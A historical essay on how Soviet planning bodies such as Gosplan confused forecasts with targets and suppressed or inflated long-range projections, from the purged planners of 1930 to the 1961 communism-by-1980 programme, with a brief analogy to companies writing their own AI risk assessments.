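# How state planning bureaucracies distorted official long-range forecasts, and what that implies for in-house AI risk assessment

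## What is the difference between a forecast, a plan and a target?

The Soviet Union ran its economy by state plan from the late 1920s until it broke up in 1991. Officials in Moscow set output figures for steel, grain, shoes and housing, and factories across the country were required to meet them. Some of those officials, along with scientists in state institutes, also had to forecast what the economy would be like in ten or twenty years. They reported to the leadership, whose policies they were judging. Many of the numbers in Soviet documents that look like forecasts were orders, and these have to be separated out before anyone can ask why a forecast failed. A 
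failed forecast may have been an honest mistake, since forecasters everywhere misjudge the distant future, but a censor may also have altered the figure, or its author may never have believed it.

### Who drew up the plans

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, was at the centre of the system. The government created it in February 1921, and in 1925 it issued its first "control figures", preliminary totals for the coming year. In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, Gregory and Harrison (2005) put its staff in the early 1930s at 900 specialists. By the 1970s it had several thousand. Their job was to work out how much steel, coal or cement the country could produce, how much each industry needed, and who would go short when needs exceeded supply.

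After a reform in 1965, some fifty ministries and departments in Moscow ran sectors such as coal, machine tools and light industry. Regional economic councils had done most of this work for the previous eight years. Kushnirsky spent almost fourteen years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine, where he led a team building statistical models of the economy, before he emigrated at the end of the 1970s. He writes in *Soviet Planning* that a ministry pressed its factories to accept high output figures but then usually sided with them in dealings with Gosplan, because it would have to answer for any shortfall.

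The Central Statistical Administration counted the results. It reported to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. It had offices in the republics and regions, and inspectors in the districts and towns. The Academy of Sciences, which ran the country's leading research institutes, supplied projections of technical change and natural resources. From 1972, its scientists worked on the Comprehensive Programme, a twenty-year forecast of science and technology for Gosplan.

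Gregory and Harrison found that Stalin made all top-level appointments himself. For the period after Stalin, Yevenko's *Planning in the U.S.S.R*, an official book for foreign readers from about 1961, gives the constitutional version, in which the Supreme Soviet, the parliament, appointed Gosplan's vice-chairmen and the Council of Ministers appointed its department heads. Kushnirsky says that the Communist Party's Central Committee usually chose both directly. For other senior posts, one of the Committee's departments approved a reserve list of candidates and could open or close positions. The two accounts are compatible if the state bodies formally approved the party's choices. The party also chose the head of the statistical administration. The Academy had a little more freedom because academicians elected its members and president by ballot, though the party leadership settled on the candidate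 for president beforehand.

The Central Committee set the plan's goals and also controlled the career of anyone in Gosplan who might have to report that the goals were out of reach.

### Annual, five-year and perspective plans

Officially, the shorter plans fitted within the longer ones. Yevenko lists twenty-year plans, control figures for five or seven years, and annual plans, with the longest guiding the rest. A plan for more than five years was called a perspective plan, and it set the general direction. The five-year plan turned that direction into figures for each branch of industry, and the annual plan specified what each factory was to make.

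An annual plan took most of the preceding year to prepare. Gosplan computed control figures in the first quarter, supervised by the Central Committee's departments. Factories and ministries spent the next two quarters filling in the detail and haggling. Factory managers wanted lower output figures and more materials, while Gosplan wanted the reverse. Towards the end, ministers came to Gosplan day after day with diagrams and tables to plead for more. After the leadership approved the plan, the final figures went back down to the factories, and sometimes bore little relation to what the factories had proposed.

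In practice, by Kushnirsky's account, the order of importance was reversed. A factory could not act on an output figure unless it was also allotted metal and fuel, and until the 1980s only the annual plan did that. The five-year plans for 1971–75 and 1976–80 did not divide materials among the ministries, and by their third year their figures were so far above those in the annual plans that he calls them practically useless. In 1972 and 1973 every ministry, republic and enterprise wrote proposals for a perspective plan covering 1976 to 1990, but the work then stopped. Planners had mostly extended past growth rates, which is similar to what Soviet economists called planning from the achieved level, or adding a percentage to the last result. Kushnirsky remarks that they were projecting the output of collective farms in 1990 without knowing whether collective farms would still exist.

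Planners in that system risked very little by writing high figures for the distant future, because nobody had to meet those figures yet. In 1973, for example, nobody had to deliver a single wagon of coal against a figure for 1990.

### One steel figure, read three ways

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, and nobody has a duty to make it come true. A target is a result that a superior tells someone to achieve, whether or not it is likely. A plan is a set of decisions about who will do what, with which materials and money, and its figures have to be consistent with one another.

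Suppose that in 1970 a planning office publishes a figure of 150 million tons for steel output in 1980. An economist who reads it as a forecast will ask whether it is the most likely outcome. If the office's own specialists privately expect about 130 million tons, give or take 10 million, the figure is already a bad forecast, even though nobody can check it against actual output until 1980. A railway official who reads it as part of a plan will ask whether there is enough ore, coke and furnace capacity to produce that much steel, and will order wagons for 150 million tons. The minister of steel reads it as a target, because his superiors will promote or dismiss him according to whether he meets it.

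If steel output in 1980 turns out to be 132 million tons, the line of 150 million was 18 million too high as a forecast. The minister has missed it as a target by 12 per cent, yet the leader who set it may be content, since the pressure perhaps produced 2 million tons more than the 130 million the specialists had expected. As a plan, it has left the railways with idle wagons, and builders and machine factories counting on steel that does not exist. It is reasonable to want a target above the forecast. Party officials spoke of the "mobilizing effect" of a figure high enough to make managers use what they were holding back. The harm comes when the office keeps only one number and does not record the specialists' forecast.

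Soviet leaders publicly mixed forecasts with plans from early on. Stalin (1927) told a party congress that American and German economic bodies had only guesses that bound nobody, whereas Soviet plans were "not forecast plans, not guess-work plans, but directive plans". Yet earlier in the same speech he had used Gosplan's figures as predictions. He said that large-scale state industry "will" grow by 15.8 per cent in the current year, compared Soviet growth with American growth, and called Gosplan's five-year estimates very conservative. A generation later, Yevenko's book also uses the same figure in both ways. It says that steel production in 1965 "will reach a top level of 91 million tons", which is worded as a forecast. But the 91 million also appears in a table of main targets, and a few pages later Yevenko explains that the assignments of the state plan are law.

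When forecasting became fashionable in the 1970s under the name prognostika, Soviet writers tried again to distinguish forecasts from plans. Forecasts, they said, lacked a "directive character": they gave planners preliminary information, and no one had to fulfil them. Kushnirsky's team forecast that Ukrainian farm output could grow by no more than 16 to 18 per cent between 1976 and 1980, while the republic's draft plan called for 25. He took the result to a senior official of the Ukrainian Gosplan, whom he considered one of the best economists there. The official rejected it, saying that even if the forecast was right, growth that low could not be justified or accepted, and that forecasts should not be "passive". This would be a coherent objection to a target, but it makes no sense as an objection to a forecast, because the harvest does not depend on what officials find acceptable. The episode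 does not prove that 16 to 18 per cent was correct, but it shows that the official rejected the forecast for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

Official reports of plan fulfilment don't help in scoring forecasts either, because the authorities could change the targets. Kushnirsky reports that in 1979 about 6,600 enterprises were behind plan after eleven months, but only 2,800 were at the end of the year, because their ministries had lowered the plans in December.

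### Suppression, self-censorship and optimistic drift

Pressure can enter at different moments in the life of a forecast, and it leaves different traces.

Suppression happens after a forecast has been made, when a superior or a censor blocks, classifies or changes it. The best evidence is a gap between the secret version and the published one, such as 130 million tons in the file and 150 in the newspaper. Secrecy was widespread enough to allow many such gaps. Gregory and Harrison report almost 4,000 published decrees between 1930 and 1941 and more than 28,000 secret ones, so the public could read roughly one in eight. These were decrees rather than forecasts, and a government may have ordinary reasons to keep an order about weapons secret. It also matters whom the authorities hid a finding from. In the 1970s Kushnirsky read memos in which department heads of the Ukrainian Gosplan told their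 superiors frankly about bad water in the Donetsk Basin and a chronic shortage of housing. The authorities often classified such papers, and the leadership could see them but the public never did.

Self-censorship happens earlier, when forecasters leave out or soften a finding because they expect punishment for it, so the finding may never have been written down. A historian can look for working calculations that are gloomier than the report their author signed, or for memoirs and private letters. Punishment of authors who did not soften their findings is a further sign, because it shows the rest what to expect. The head of the light industry department in the Ukrainian Gosplan lost his job after he kept to a projection of 20 per cent growth for 1976–80 despite instructions to raise it. Kushnirsky cautions that the man may have had other failures behind him and that officials of that rank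 did not lose their jobs over one mistake, but "nobody knows which mistake may be the last". He adds that planners could not put unwelcome trends such as rising material costs into their projections, even when they thought them inevitable, and found it safer to look for excuses afterwards. This is one man's testimony, mostly about one republic, and a dismissal shows only that other forecasters had a motive to soften their findings. A historian would need the altered draft to show that any of them did so.

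In optimistic drift, a forecast moves towards what its sponsor wants as it passes through drafts, offices or successive editions. A figure might be 130 at the institute, 138 at the ministry and 150 by the time it reaches the Central Committee. This can happen without a censor and perhaps without a frightened author. Comparing drafts can reveal drift, but it can also mislead in the Soviet case. Factories understated what they could do in order to get an easy plan, and Gosplan knew it, so an increase between drafts was sometimes a fair correction. Lower-level bodies could also push a figure up in their own interest. For the 1976–80 plan, the Ukrainian Gosplan projected a larger population for Ukraine than Moscow did, since consumer supplies depended on the headcount, and Moscow's lower figure largely prevailed. Interpreting a change between drafts therefore requires comparing the figures with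 what eventually happened.

The test of one-sided errors checks whether forecasts miss in the same direction more often than chance would explain. If a forecaster is as likely to guess too high as too low, and the forecasts are independent, the chance that nine or more out of ten are too high is 11 in 1,024, or about one per cent. A long run of errors in the sponsor's favour is therefore hard to attribute to luck, but it could come from a shared mistake. Ten forecasts from the same year rest on the same assumptions, so one bad harvest or one overrated technology can make them all too high. Comparing them with forecasts by people who had a different employer, or none, helps to distinguish a shared mistake from the sponsor's influence. The test works only on forecasts, because a target that a leader deliberately sets above the likely result should exceed the outcome nearly every time.

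### When a warning changes the outcome

Some forecasts affect the thing they describe. Suppose an analyst warns in 1972 that a shortage of coke will limit steel output in 1980 to 120 million tons. The government believes her and builds coke ovens, and output reaches 140 million. Her forecast was self-defeating. Judged only against actual output, it was wrong by 20 million tons, although her warning may have been exactly right and very useful. A self-fulfilling forecast, by contrast, gains credit it may not deserve. For example, the leadership might announce that output will be 150 million tons, take coal and labour from other industries to reach that figure, and then praise its planners' foresight.

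Soviet forecasters could not avoid the problem, because the purpose of their work was to influence policy. A paper issued by UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, says that one type of forecast is worth making where the state can plan the country's development, and that the twenty-year Comprehensive Programme had to incorporate the findings of many such studies.

A partial remedy is to state the condition in the forecast, for example "120 million tons if nobody builds new coke ovens." Once the ovens are built, no one can score the final figure, but people can still check the steps in the reasoning, such as whether coke stocks were falling in 1973 and 1974 as the analyst had said they would. Warnings that the authorities suppressed are easier to judge. If nobody acted on them, the outcome is a reasonably fair test of whether they were right, so the forecasts a government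 ignored can be better evidence than the ones it used.

Companies that build AI models also employ the people who write the official assessments of how dangerous those models are, and a gloomy assessment can delay a product the company wants to sell. An outsider reading one has to ask, as a historian does about the steel figure, whether the writers reported what they expected or what their employer needed them to say.

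## How did Soviet planners lose the freedom to predict shortfalls, 1925–1950?

In the 1970s, a senior official of the Ukrainian Gosplan told Kushnirsky that forecasts should not be "passive". This had been one side of an argument that planners in Moscow carried on in print fifty years earlier. In the mid-1920s the Soviet Union still had a mixed economy under the New Economic Policy. More than 20 million peasant households farmed for themselves, and economists who did not belong to the Communist Party held senior posts at Gosplan. These economists could say that the government's plans would fall short, and Gosplan's own journal, *Planovoe khoziaistvo* ("Planned Economy"), printed what they wrote, but by the spring of 1931 the best known of them were in prison.

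### Genetic and teleological planning

Planners of the "genetic" school projected existing trends forward, such as those in harvests, savings and factory capacity. The "teleological" school (from the Greek *telos*, "purpose") chose the goal first and worked back to the steps needed to reach it.

The two camps were closer than their labels suggest. Bazarov (1926), in *On the Methodology for Drafting Perspective Plans*, wanted to use both methods, although his opponents treated him as a leader of the genetic school. He argued that planners had to forecast peasant farming from past behaviour and world markets because the state did not control it, whereas in state industry the government decided what to build. His colleague Groman's position is less clear from the surviving extracts, but *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, an anthology of these debates, groups him with Bazarov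 as someone who kept reminding policy makers that they were constrained by limited capacity, fixed relations between sectors, and commitments already made.

Bazarov also forecast that industrial growth rates would fall, which later counted against him. Industry was growing fast in 1926 because factories idle since the civil war were reopening, which cost little. Once they were all running, growth would depend on new plants, which require years of spending on cement and wages before they make anything.

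Strumilin, a communist economist at Gosplan, made the teleological case in *Perspective Guide Lines for 1926/27–1930/31* (1927). He wrote that prediction matters most in a one-year plan, because the last harvest and past investment determine almost everything. Over ten or fifteen years, the state can move so much labour and capital that projecting old trends would only produce an enlarged version of the past. The figures in a long plan were therefore "only targets, not forecasts". In *Answer to Our Critics*, his closing speech to a congress of planners, he added that nobody draws up a plan for the next solar eclipse, because it will happen anyway, whereas the growth of Soviet industry depended on the government's decisions. A planner who had to predict outcomes would also have to predict those decisions, and Strumilin asked what scientific method could forecast the resolutions of the Politburo,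 the party's ruling committee.

Kondratiev, who had founded the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow to study business conditions, argued in *Critical Remarks on the Plan for the Development of the National Economy* (1927) that a target is realistic only if it matches what effort will achieve in the conditions of the time, which nobody can judge without a forecast. Strumilin liked to compare planning with engineering. Kondratiev replied that an engineer designing a building takes the materials and money as given, while the planner of a whole economy has to work out how much of either there will be.

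Kondratiev especially criticised the precision of Gosplan's draft. It had industrial output growing by 69.3 per cent in five years, farm output by 24.1 per cent, accumulation (the savings available for investment) by 93 per cent and labour productivity by 49 per cent, and many of its series gave a figure for every year. He accepted the use of numbers in principle, but objected that the published material gave no reason why industry should grow by 69.3 per cent rather than some other figure. He found the reasoning circular, because the growth of machine-building depended on the size of its market, that market was mainly industry itself, and the growth of industry was the number the planners were trying to find. Gosplan answered such doubts by pointing to its balances, the tables that matched each product's supply with its uses. Kondratiev said that balances prove only that the figures agree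 with one another, and that one can draw up any number of consistent economies that could never exist. He called relying on exact figures without grounds "statistical fetishism" and warned that it could harm anyone who used them as a guide.

Goland (2019), in *The Perspective Planning under NEP*, judges that Bazarov and Kondratiev were right to call the 1927 draft unbalanced. Strumilin told the congress that the plan's tasks were realizable "provided a sufficient will to realize them is exercised". No result could refute a plan defended this way, because any shortfall could be blamed on a lack of will. A colleague who predicted a shortfall could be suspected of lacking will too. Strumilin may not have intended this, since he said in the same speech that a planner "must defend his opinions whether or not they are shared by his superiors".

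### The first five-year plan

Gosplan's final draft, ready in early 1929, had a minimum and an optimum variant. Pig iron output was to rise from about 3.3 million tons in 1927/28 to 8 million by 1932/33 under the minimum variant and 10 million under the optimum. Coal output was to rise from about 35 million tons to 68 million or 75 million. The optimum also assumed that labour productivity would rise by 110 per cent, industrial costs would fall by 35 per cent and farm yields would improve by 35 per cent.

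The planners attached four conditions to the optimum variant: five good harvests in a row, more foreign trade and help than in 1928, a sharp improvement in productivity and costs, and a smaller share of state spending on the military. Lewin (1973), in *The Disappearance of Planning in the Plan*, takes the first condition as proof that they did not take the higher figures seriously, since nobody in Russia expected five good harvests in a row. He thinks they really believed in the minimum variant. Lewin is inferring what they believed, but the conditions are in print, and they made the optimum variant a conditional forecast that a reader could check. In February 1929 Bazarov warned Gosplan's governing board that starting so many projects without trained staff guaranteed chaos. He said the programme would take seven years "if not ten" and could waste enough money to discredit industrialization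 itself.

Three members of the Politburo, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, preferred the minimum, though they did not oppose planning. Rykov (1929), in *The Situation in the Soviet Union*, called the existence of a five-year plan "a decided step forward". He also criticised most of the optimum's targets in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, in April 1929. But Stalin's majority was by then driving all three from power, so supporting a low figure meant supporting them. A party conference endorsed the optimum that month, and in May the Congress of Soviets made it law, which bound everyone to its figures whatever happened to the harvest.

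In the autumn of 1928, Kuibyshev, a Politburo member who ran the state body in charge of industry, wrote to his wife that he could not make the totals balance in his version of the industrial plan. He could not cut investment, because that meant cutting the growth rate, so he would have to accept "an almost unmanageable task" in lowering costs. In other words, he fixed the growth rate first and then, without anyone censoring him, wrote down whatever cost reduction would make the sums come out. His own experts had given him good reason to doubt that costs would fall so far.

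In a well-known joke from the same months, planners said that they would rather stand for high growth rates than sit for low ones (in Russian, to "sit" also means to be in prison). The line is often quoted as Strumilin's own opinion. Lewin traces it to an article by Strumilin in the first issue of *Planovoe khoziaistvo* for 1929, and in the fuller wording that Gregory and Harrison quote, Strumilin is reporting what some specialists were "already admitting in the corridors". This is hearsay and names nobody, but it appeared in Gosplan's own journal more than a year before the police arrested the leading planners, so memoirists did not invent the fear afterwards. The planners also had the recent example of a group of mining engineers from the Shakhty district, whom a court had tried for sabotage in 1928.

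The plan that emerged from all this was out of date within months. Kviring, in *Preliminary Remarks on the Control Figures for 1929/30*, reported from inside Gosplan that the government had already raised the targets for one branch after another, and that planned investment in non-ferrous metals was to double. By February 1930 officials were talking of 17 to 20 million tons of pig iron, 120 to 150 million tons of coal, and 450,000 tractors where the plan had said 55,000. Lewin compares the yearly targets for industrial growth with the official results:

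| Year | Target (per cent) | Official result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929/30 | 32 | 22 |
| 1931 | 45 | 20 |
| 1932 | 36 | 15 |
| 1933 | 16.5 | 5 |

Every result is below its target, but more importantly, the critics were right to predict slower growth and great waste. Growth slowed, and the state spent 41.6 billion rubles on investment instead of the planned 22 billion. Productivity officially rose by 41 per cent instead of 110, while costs rose and real wages fell. Collectivization, which forced peasants into state-controlled farms, wrecked agriculture and ended in famine.

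The critics were not right about everything. Pig iron output was only about 6 million tons in 1932, but it passed 10 million in 1934, sooner than the seven to ten years Bazarov had predicted. Scholars also dispute how impossible the plan was on paper. The economist Holland Hunter tested whether its investments could have produced its outputs in time and found that they could not. Davies and Wheatcroft replied, in *Further Thoughts on the First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, that Hunter's test exaggerated the inconsistency because it treated all investment as new construction, though re-equipping an old factory takes less time.

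The leadership kept the public from comparing the plan with its actual results. On 1 February 1933, according to an article from the Hoover Institution, which holds microfilms of the party archives, the Politburo reviewed a top-secret report on the plan's disappointing results. It then forbade every agency, republic and region to publish its own results until the official report came out, and required them to get Gosplan's permission after that. The official report claimed that industry had reached 93.7 per cent of its target.

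### The arrests of 1930 and 1931

Feldman (2021), in *The Phenomenon of the Journal "Planovoe khoziaistvo"*, finds that the journal's contributors could present the main ideas of economics to managers and officials until the Central Committee met in April 1929. They quickly lost that freedom afterwards. In a letter, Stalin told Molotov, his closest deputy, to "smash the nest" of bourgeois politicians in Gosplan and the statistical administration and hound them out of Moscow.

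In the summer of 1930 the secret police arrested Kondratiev, Groman and Bazarov. They accused Kondratiev of leading a "Labour Peasant Party", which they had invented. Groman became the chief defendant at a public trial in March 1931, where fourteen men, several of them planners and economists, confessed to sabotaging the economy on behalf of the Mensheviks, a banned socialist party. The court sentenced Groman to ten years. Kondratiev received eight years without a public trial, and in 1938 the police shot him. The authorities annulled his death sentence in 1962 but did not settle the Labour Peasant Party case until 1987, according to the introduction to his selected works, *Long Cycles of Conjuncture and the Theory of Foresight* (Kondratiev, Yakovets and Abalkin, 2002).

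The charges against these men included their forecasts but covered much more, and Stalin had other reasons to want non-party experts out of the way. In late 1930 *Planovoe khoziaistvo* devoted nearly forty pages to what it called the wrecking theory of Groman and Bazarov, quoting at length Bazarov's 1926 prediction that growth rates would fall. Some of the article is ordinary economic argument, such as the point that building a steelworks requires more metal and cement, so construction need not hold back output. The article also claims that socialism would speed up growth because it had removed landlords and other idle consumers. It then says that the theory served "the purposes of the wreckers" by slowing the country's development.

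The article claimed that growth had not slackened, contrary to Bazarov's prediction. This was true at the time on the official figures, which showed growth rising from 20 per cent in 1928/29 to 22 per cent the following year. Growth then fell to 20, 15 and 5 per cent over the next three years. Lewin gives official averages of 19.2, 17.1 and 13.2 per cent a year for the first three five-year plans. By the time growth had slowed as Bazarov predicted, he could not have pointed this out in any journal.

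Planners who were enthusiastic about high targets lost their jobs too. In 1930 Strumilin lost his post at Gosplan, as did its chairman, Krzhizhanovsky, an old comrade of Lenin's. Molotov boasted to the Central Committee that the old Gosplan was gone "with all its old-fashioned planners".

### The census of 1937

The authorities punished people for a population count that contradicted a forecast. The second five-year plan, for 1933 to 1937, projected that the Soviet Union would have 180.7 million people by the end of the period. Stalin told the party congress of January 1934 that there were already 168 million. The census of 6 January 1937 counted 162 million.

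That was 6 million fewer people than Stalin had announced three years earlier, and nearly 19 million fewer than the plan projected for the end of the year. Another year's births could have closed only a small part of the gap with the plan. Most of the rest was due to the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed at least 5 million people, and to the births it prevented. Local registry offices had missed many of the deaths, so even an honest projection from registered births and deaths would have been too high. The plan's projection assumed that the growth of the 1920s would continue, and nobody in authority was willing to adjust it for the famine.

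In September 1937 the government annulled the census, declaring that its organisers had grossly violated the elementary principles of statistics. The police shot Kraval, the head of the statistical administration, and Kvitkin, who ran the census bureau. Others went to prison or the camps. A new census in January 1939 produced a total of 170.6 million people, and demographers who later worked in the archives concluded that officials had inflated it, probably by one to three million.

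The statisticians of 1937 reported a population of 162 million, though they knew this contradicted what Stalin had said. Their successors in 1939 had reason to censor themselves because they knew the 1937 statisticians had been punished.

### Was Gosplan there to tell Stalin the truth?

The economic historian Paul Gregory has argued from the archives that Stalin kept Gosplan as a source of candid reporting even after the purges. In Gregory and Harrison's account, Stalin held his ministers responsible for output and therefore did not trust them to report it truthfully, which economists call a principal–agent problem. Stalin's remedy was to keep one small agency that ran no factories. Gosplan's leaders could keep his confidence by reporting honestly on the ministers, without having to make the economy succeed themselves.

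Some of the evidence for this is strong. Gosplan turned down executive work when it could. It refused, for example, to allocate goods to individual customers, on the grounds that it was "not a supply organization". Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* also cites the cuts of 1931. In July of that year Kuibyshev, by then head of Gosplan, proposed lowering the most unrealistic targets. The goal for 1937 had been 45 million tons of pig iron, though the ministry's own plants had made only 5 million in 1930. Gosplan suggested 25 to 30 million. In November the Politburo also lowered the target for 1932 from 17 million tons to between 9 and 10 million. The plan that the party finally approved in 1934 set a target of 16 million tons for 1937, which was within about 10 per cent of the 14.5 million the country produced.

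But Gregory also notes that Gosplan had been purged only a year earlier for supporting moderate plans, and would not have proposed lower targets without Stalin's approval. Kondratiev and Bazarov had raised their doubts unasked, while Kuibyshev raised his once Stalin was ready to hear them. In between, the country built for two years to targets that it then abandoned.

Gosplan's modesty may also have come from fear. Gregory and Harrison themselves say that after the purge it "limited its exposure by doing as little as possible". An office may avoid decisions to protect its neutrality or because its staff are afraid, and its paperwork would look much the same either way. Although the planners ran no factories, they were still vulnerable to the people who did. *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives* (Gregory 2003) reports that when Gosplan or the finance ministry tried to make builders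 account for their costs, the builders could fend them off by accusing them of sabotaging vital projects.

Gregory's argument applies best to reports on other people's performance. Gosplan had no stake in whether the minister of heavy industry met his plan, so it could tell Stalin when the minister fell short. But a long-range forecast is a judgment on the leader's own policy, and on that subject Gosplan was no more independent than anyone else.

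Voznesensky, who became chairman in 1938 at the age of thirty-four, came closest to the role Gregory describes. Stalin praised him for disagreeing openly while other colleagues settled their differences in private and presented Stalin with a united front. At a Politburo meeting in December 1947, Stalin called the investment plan "very swollen" and wanted to cut it from 60 billion rubles to 40 billion. Voznesensky persuaded him to accept 50 billion, and the final figure was 55 billion. In this case, though, Voznesensky contradicted Stalin to get more investment.

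In March 1949 the Politburo dismissed Voznesensky, mainly on the accusation that Gosplan had deliberately set industry's output plan for the first quarter of that year too low. Investigators then found that secret papers were missing from Gosplan's offices, which strengthened the case against him. He was shot in October 1950, along with several party leaders from Leningrad. Historians generally see the affair as a struggle over who would succeed Stalin, and Gregory writes that Voznesensky's Politburo colleagues conspired against him. His rivals may have picked the charge about the low plan because it would turn Stalin against him.

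The charge partly fits Gregory's account, because if Gosplan existed to give Stalin honest figures, a false one was the worst offence its chairman could commit. But the two episodes also taught planners that a plan Stalin thought too low was more dangerous to them than one he thought too high. When he thought a plan was too high in 1947, he trimmed it and nobody lost his job, but when he came to believe in 1949 that a plan was too low, the head of Gosplan was dismissed and later executed.

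## Why did the forecast of communism by 1980 fail?

In 1947, two years before his dismissal, Voznesensky joined a commission that was writing a new programme for the Communist Party. A party programme set out the party's goals for the country over the next twenty or thirty years, and the one in force dated from 1919. The new one was to describe the transition to communism, the stage at which people would receive goods according to their needs rather than their work. Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger found in *Building communism by numbers* that the drafters took figures from a long-range plan that Gosplan was preparing. The commission's chairman died in 1948, the work stopped, and the public never saw the figures.

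Khrushchev, who led the party from 1953 to 1964, restarted the project and published the result. In October 1961 a party congress adopted the Third Programme, which forecast that the Soviet Union would produce more per head than the United States by 1970 and would have built communism "in the main" by 1980.

### How planners arrived at the figures

Two senior economists, Strumilin and Varga, wrote the first papers for the new programme in 1958. Strumilin had told planners in 1927 that the figures in a long-term plan were only targets. In the 1958 papers, he and Varga predicted that communism would arrive within 10 to 15 years, and that Soviet industry would overtake American industry in total output by 1964 and in output per head by 1971. Khrushchev was not satisfied. His son, Sergei Khrushchev (2010), writes in *Nikita Khrushchev: Reformer* that the papers gave dates without explaining what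 the country had to do to meet them. He adds that his father wanted government offices to do the calculations, because academics would never be held accountable for theirs.

Two agencies prepared the forecast, and their chairmen detested each other. Novikov ran Gosplan, and Zasyadko, a former coal minister, ran the State Scientific-Economic Council (Gosekonomsovet), which existed only from 1959 to 1962. The council's main task was the General Perspective, a multivolume plan covering every industry and region. The first version was to run from 1959 to 1975, and the planners later moved the end date to 1980.

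*The Strategic Plan for the "Building of Communism" in the USSR* (Vodichev and Ablazhey, 2023) draws on the General Perspective's files in the state archive. Industrial output was to grow ninefold in Western Siberia and seventeenfold in Eastern Siberia. The planners expected Western Siberia to specialise in coal, steel, chemicals, timber and grain. They left out oil, which became the region's most important product, because geologists had not yet found the big fields. No sponsor wanted that mistake, which shows that a twenty-year forecast can go badly wrong without pressure on the planners.

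In December 1959 the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, ordered a programme based on an economic projection for the next 15 to 20 years. Ponomarev, a Central Committee official, took about a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians to a sanatorium outside Moscow to write it. They started from the General Perspective, and Fokin and colleagues report that Gosekonomsovet's 480 files supplied nearly all the baseline numbers. The 1961 congress adopted the totals when it approved the Programme, but no official body ever approved the General Perspective, whose volumes were supposed to show how the country would reach them.

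The two offices disagreed about growth rates. Gosplan proposed industrial growth of 9.6 per cent a year in the 1960s and 9.4 per cent a year over the whole twenty years, which compounds to a sixfold increase. Zasyadko circulated a paper arguing for faster growth. Khrushchev and his first deputy, Kosygin, sided with Gosplan. On 17 June 1961 Khrushchev told the Presidium to leave the figures alone, adding that "this is a forecast, not concrete plans".

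After the Programme failed, people disputed who had written it. Novikov wrote in his memoirs that Zasyadko's office had prepared the economic part. Burlatsky, a party official who also wrote memoirs, recalled Zasyadko bringing the drafters numbers that were practically plucked out of the air. Zasyadko died without leaving his own account. Sergei Khrushchev isn't neutral, because he is defending his father, but he quotes the record of the June meeting, and Gosplan's 9.4 per cent annual growth rate matches the sixfold increase in the Programme. The accounts are consistent if Gosekonomsovet supplied the starting figures and Gosplan the growth rates. Gosplan was seen as the cautious side in this argument, but official statistics later showed industry growing by about 7 per cent a year, less than either office had suggested.

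### The targets and the results

Six days after Khrushchev presented the Programme to the congress, the CIA finished a confidential memorandum on it, *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961). The memorandum's appendix lists the targets under the heading "Twenty Year Forecasts". The table below compares the main targets with the official Soviet results that Vodichev and Ablazhey give for 1980. The productivity target is for industry, and the income target is per head.

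| Measure | Promised growth, 1960–80 | Per cent a year | Official result | Per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 5 times | 8.4 | about 3 times | 5.6 |
| Industrial output | 6 times | 9.4 | about 4 times | 7.2 |
| Farm output | 3.5 times | 6.5 | about 1.5 times | 2.0 |
| Labour productivity | 4 to 4.2 times | 7.2 to 7.4 | about 2.5 times | 4.7 |
| Real incomes | 3.5 times | 6.5 | more than 2 times | over 3.5 |

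The results come from official growth figures, which were unreliable and probably flattering, so the true gaps were probably wider.

The twentieth root of 5 is 1.084, so growing fivefold in twenty years, as forecast, takes growth of 8.4 per cent a year. Growing threefold takes 5.6 per cent. If national income in 1960 is 100, the faster rate brings it to 150 by 1965, 224 by 1970 and 500 by 1980, while the slower rate brings it to 132, 173 and 300. An official checking progress after five years would have found the country 12 per cent behind, a gap that a couple of good harvests might have seemed able to close, but after twenty years the gap was 40 per cent.

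Industry achieved three-fifths of its promised increase (300 per cent instead of 500), but farming achieved only a fifth (50 per cent instead of 250). Any explanation of the failure has to account for that difference too.

### Was it honest extrapolation?

Someone forecasting in good faith in 1960 had good reason to be optimistic. Soviet industry had officially grown by 11.8 per cent a year over the previous decade and farm output by 6.2 per cent a year since 1955. Both planning offices projected these trends forward, though Gosplan allowed for some slowing in industry. The boast about overtaking America also depended heavily on two assumptions unrelated to future Soviet growth. The planning offices put Soviet industrial output at 60 per cent of the American level and assumed that American industry would grow by at most 3 per cent a year, so they calculated that the Soviet Union would draw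 level in about eight years. The CIA put Soviet output at 42 per cent of the American level and allowed for American growth of 4.5 per cent a year, which would make the two countries about equal in 1980.

The CIA analysts also found Khrushchev's industrial target believable. In their 1961 memorandum, they wrote that it appeared "on the face of it, to be feasible", since it continued the pace of recent years and the planned investment looked sufficient. They thought the productivity target too optimistic but expected the planners to make up the difference by hiring more workers. They were much more sceptical of the other targets. They wrote that the farm target would "almost certainly not be achieved", because it required new crop strains and a more efficient organisation than Soviet agriculture had. They considered the planned fall in the number of farm workers very unlikely, and did not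 think the promises to consumers were "at all likely to be met". Vodichev and Ablazhey, relying on a later history of the agency's work, say that the CIA considered the goal of world economic leadership completely unattainable, but the 1961 memorandum is milder than that about industry.

Soviet planners and American analysts made much the same mistake about industry, and it need not have come from pressure on the planners, although the CIA had its own reasons to take Soviet industry seriously. The farm target is harder to excuse, since foreigners with far less information rejected it within a week. It relied on a growth rate of 6.2 per cent a year, taken from five years in which Khrushchev's campaign was ploughing up virgin land in Kazakhstan and Siberia, a gain that could not be repeated on the same land. Gosplan had given a range of 5.7 to 6.5 per cent a year for farming, which would multiply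 output by between three and three and a half over twenty years, and the party promised the top of that range.

The planners also seem to have expected growth to recover, rather than simply extending the trend. National income grew by 12.3 per cent in the best year of the 1950s and by 7.7 per cent in the worst, and the rate was falling. Twenty years of growth at 7.7 per cent would have multiplied national income by 4.4, so to promise a fivefold increase, the planners had to assume that the slowdown would partly reverse. According to Vodichev and Ablazhey, the leadership saw the slowdown as a pause before another surge, and for that reason abandoned the 1956–60 five-year plan partway through and replaced it with an equally ambitious seven-year plan.

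The productivity target also required growth to accelerate. Output per industrial worker had been rising by 6.5 per cent a year, and the planners projected increases of about 7 per cent a year in the 1960s and nearly 8 per cent a year in the 1970s.

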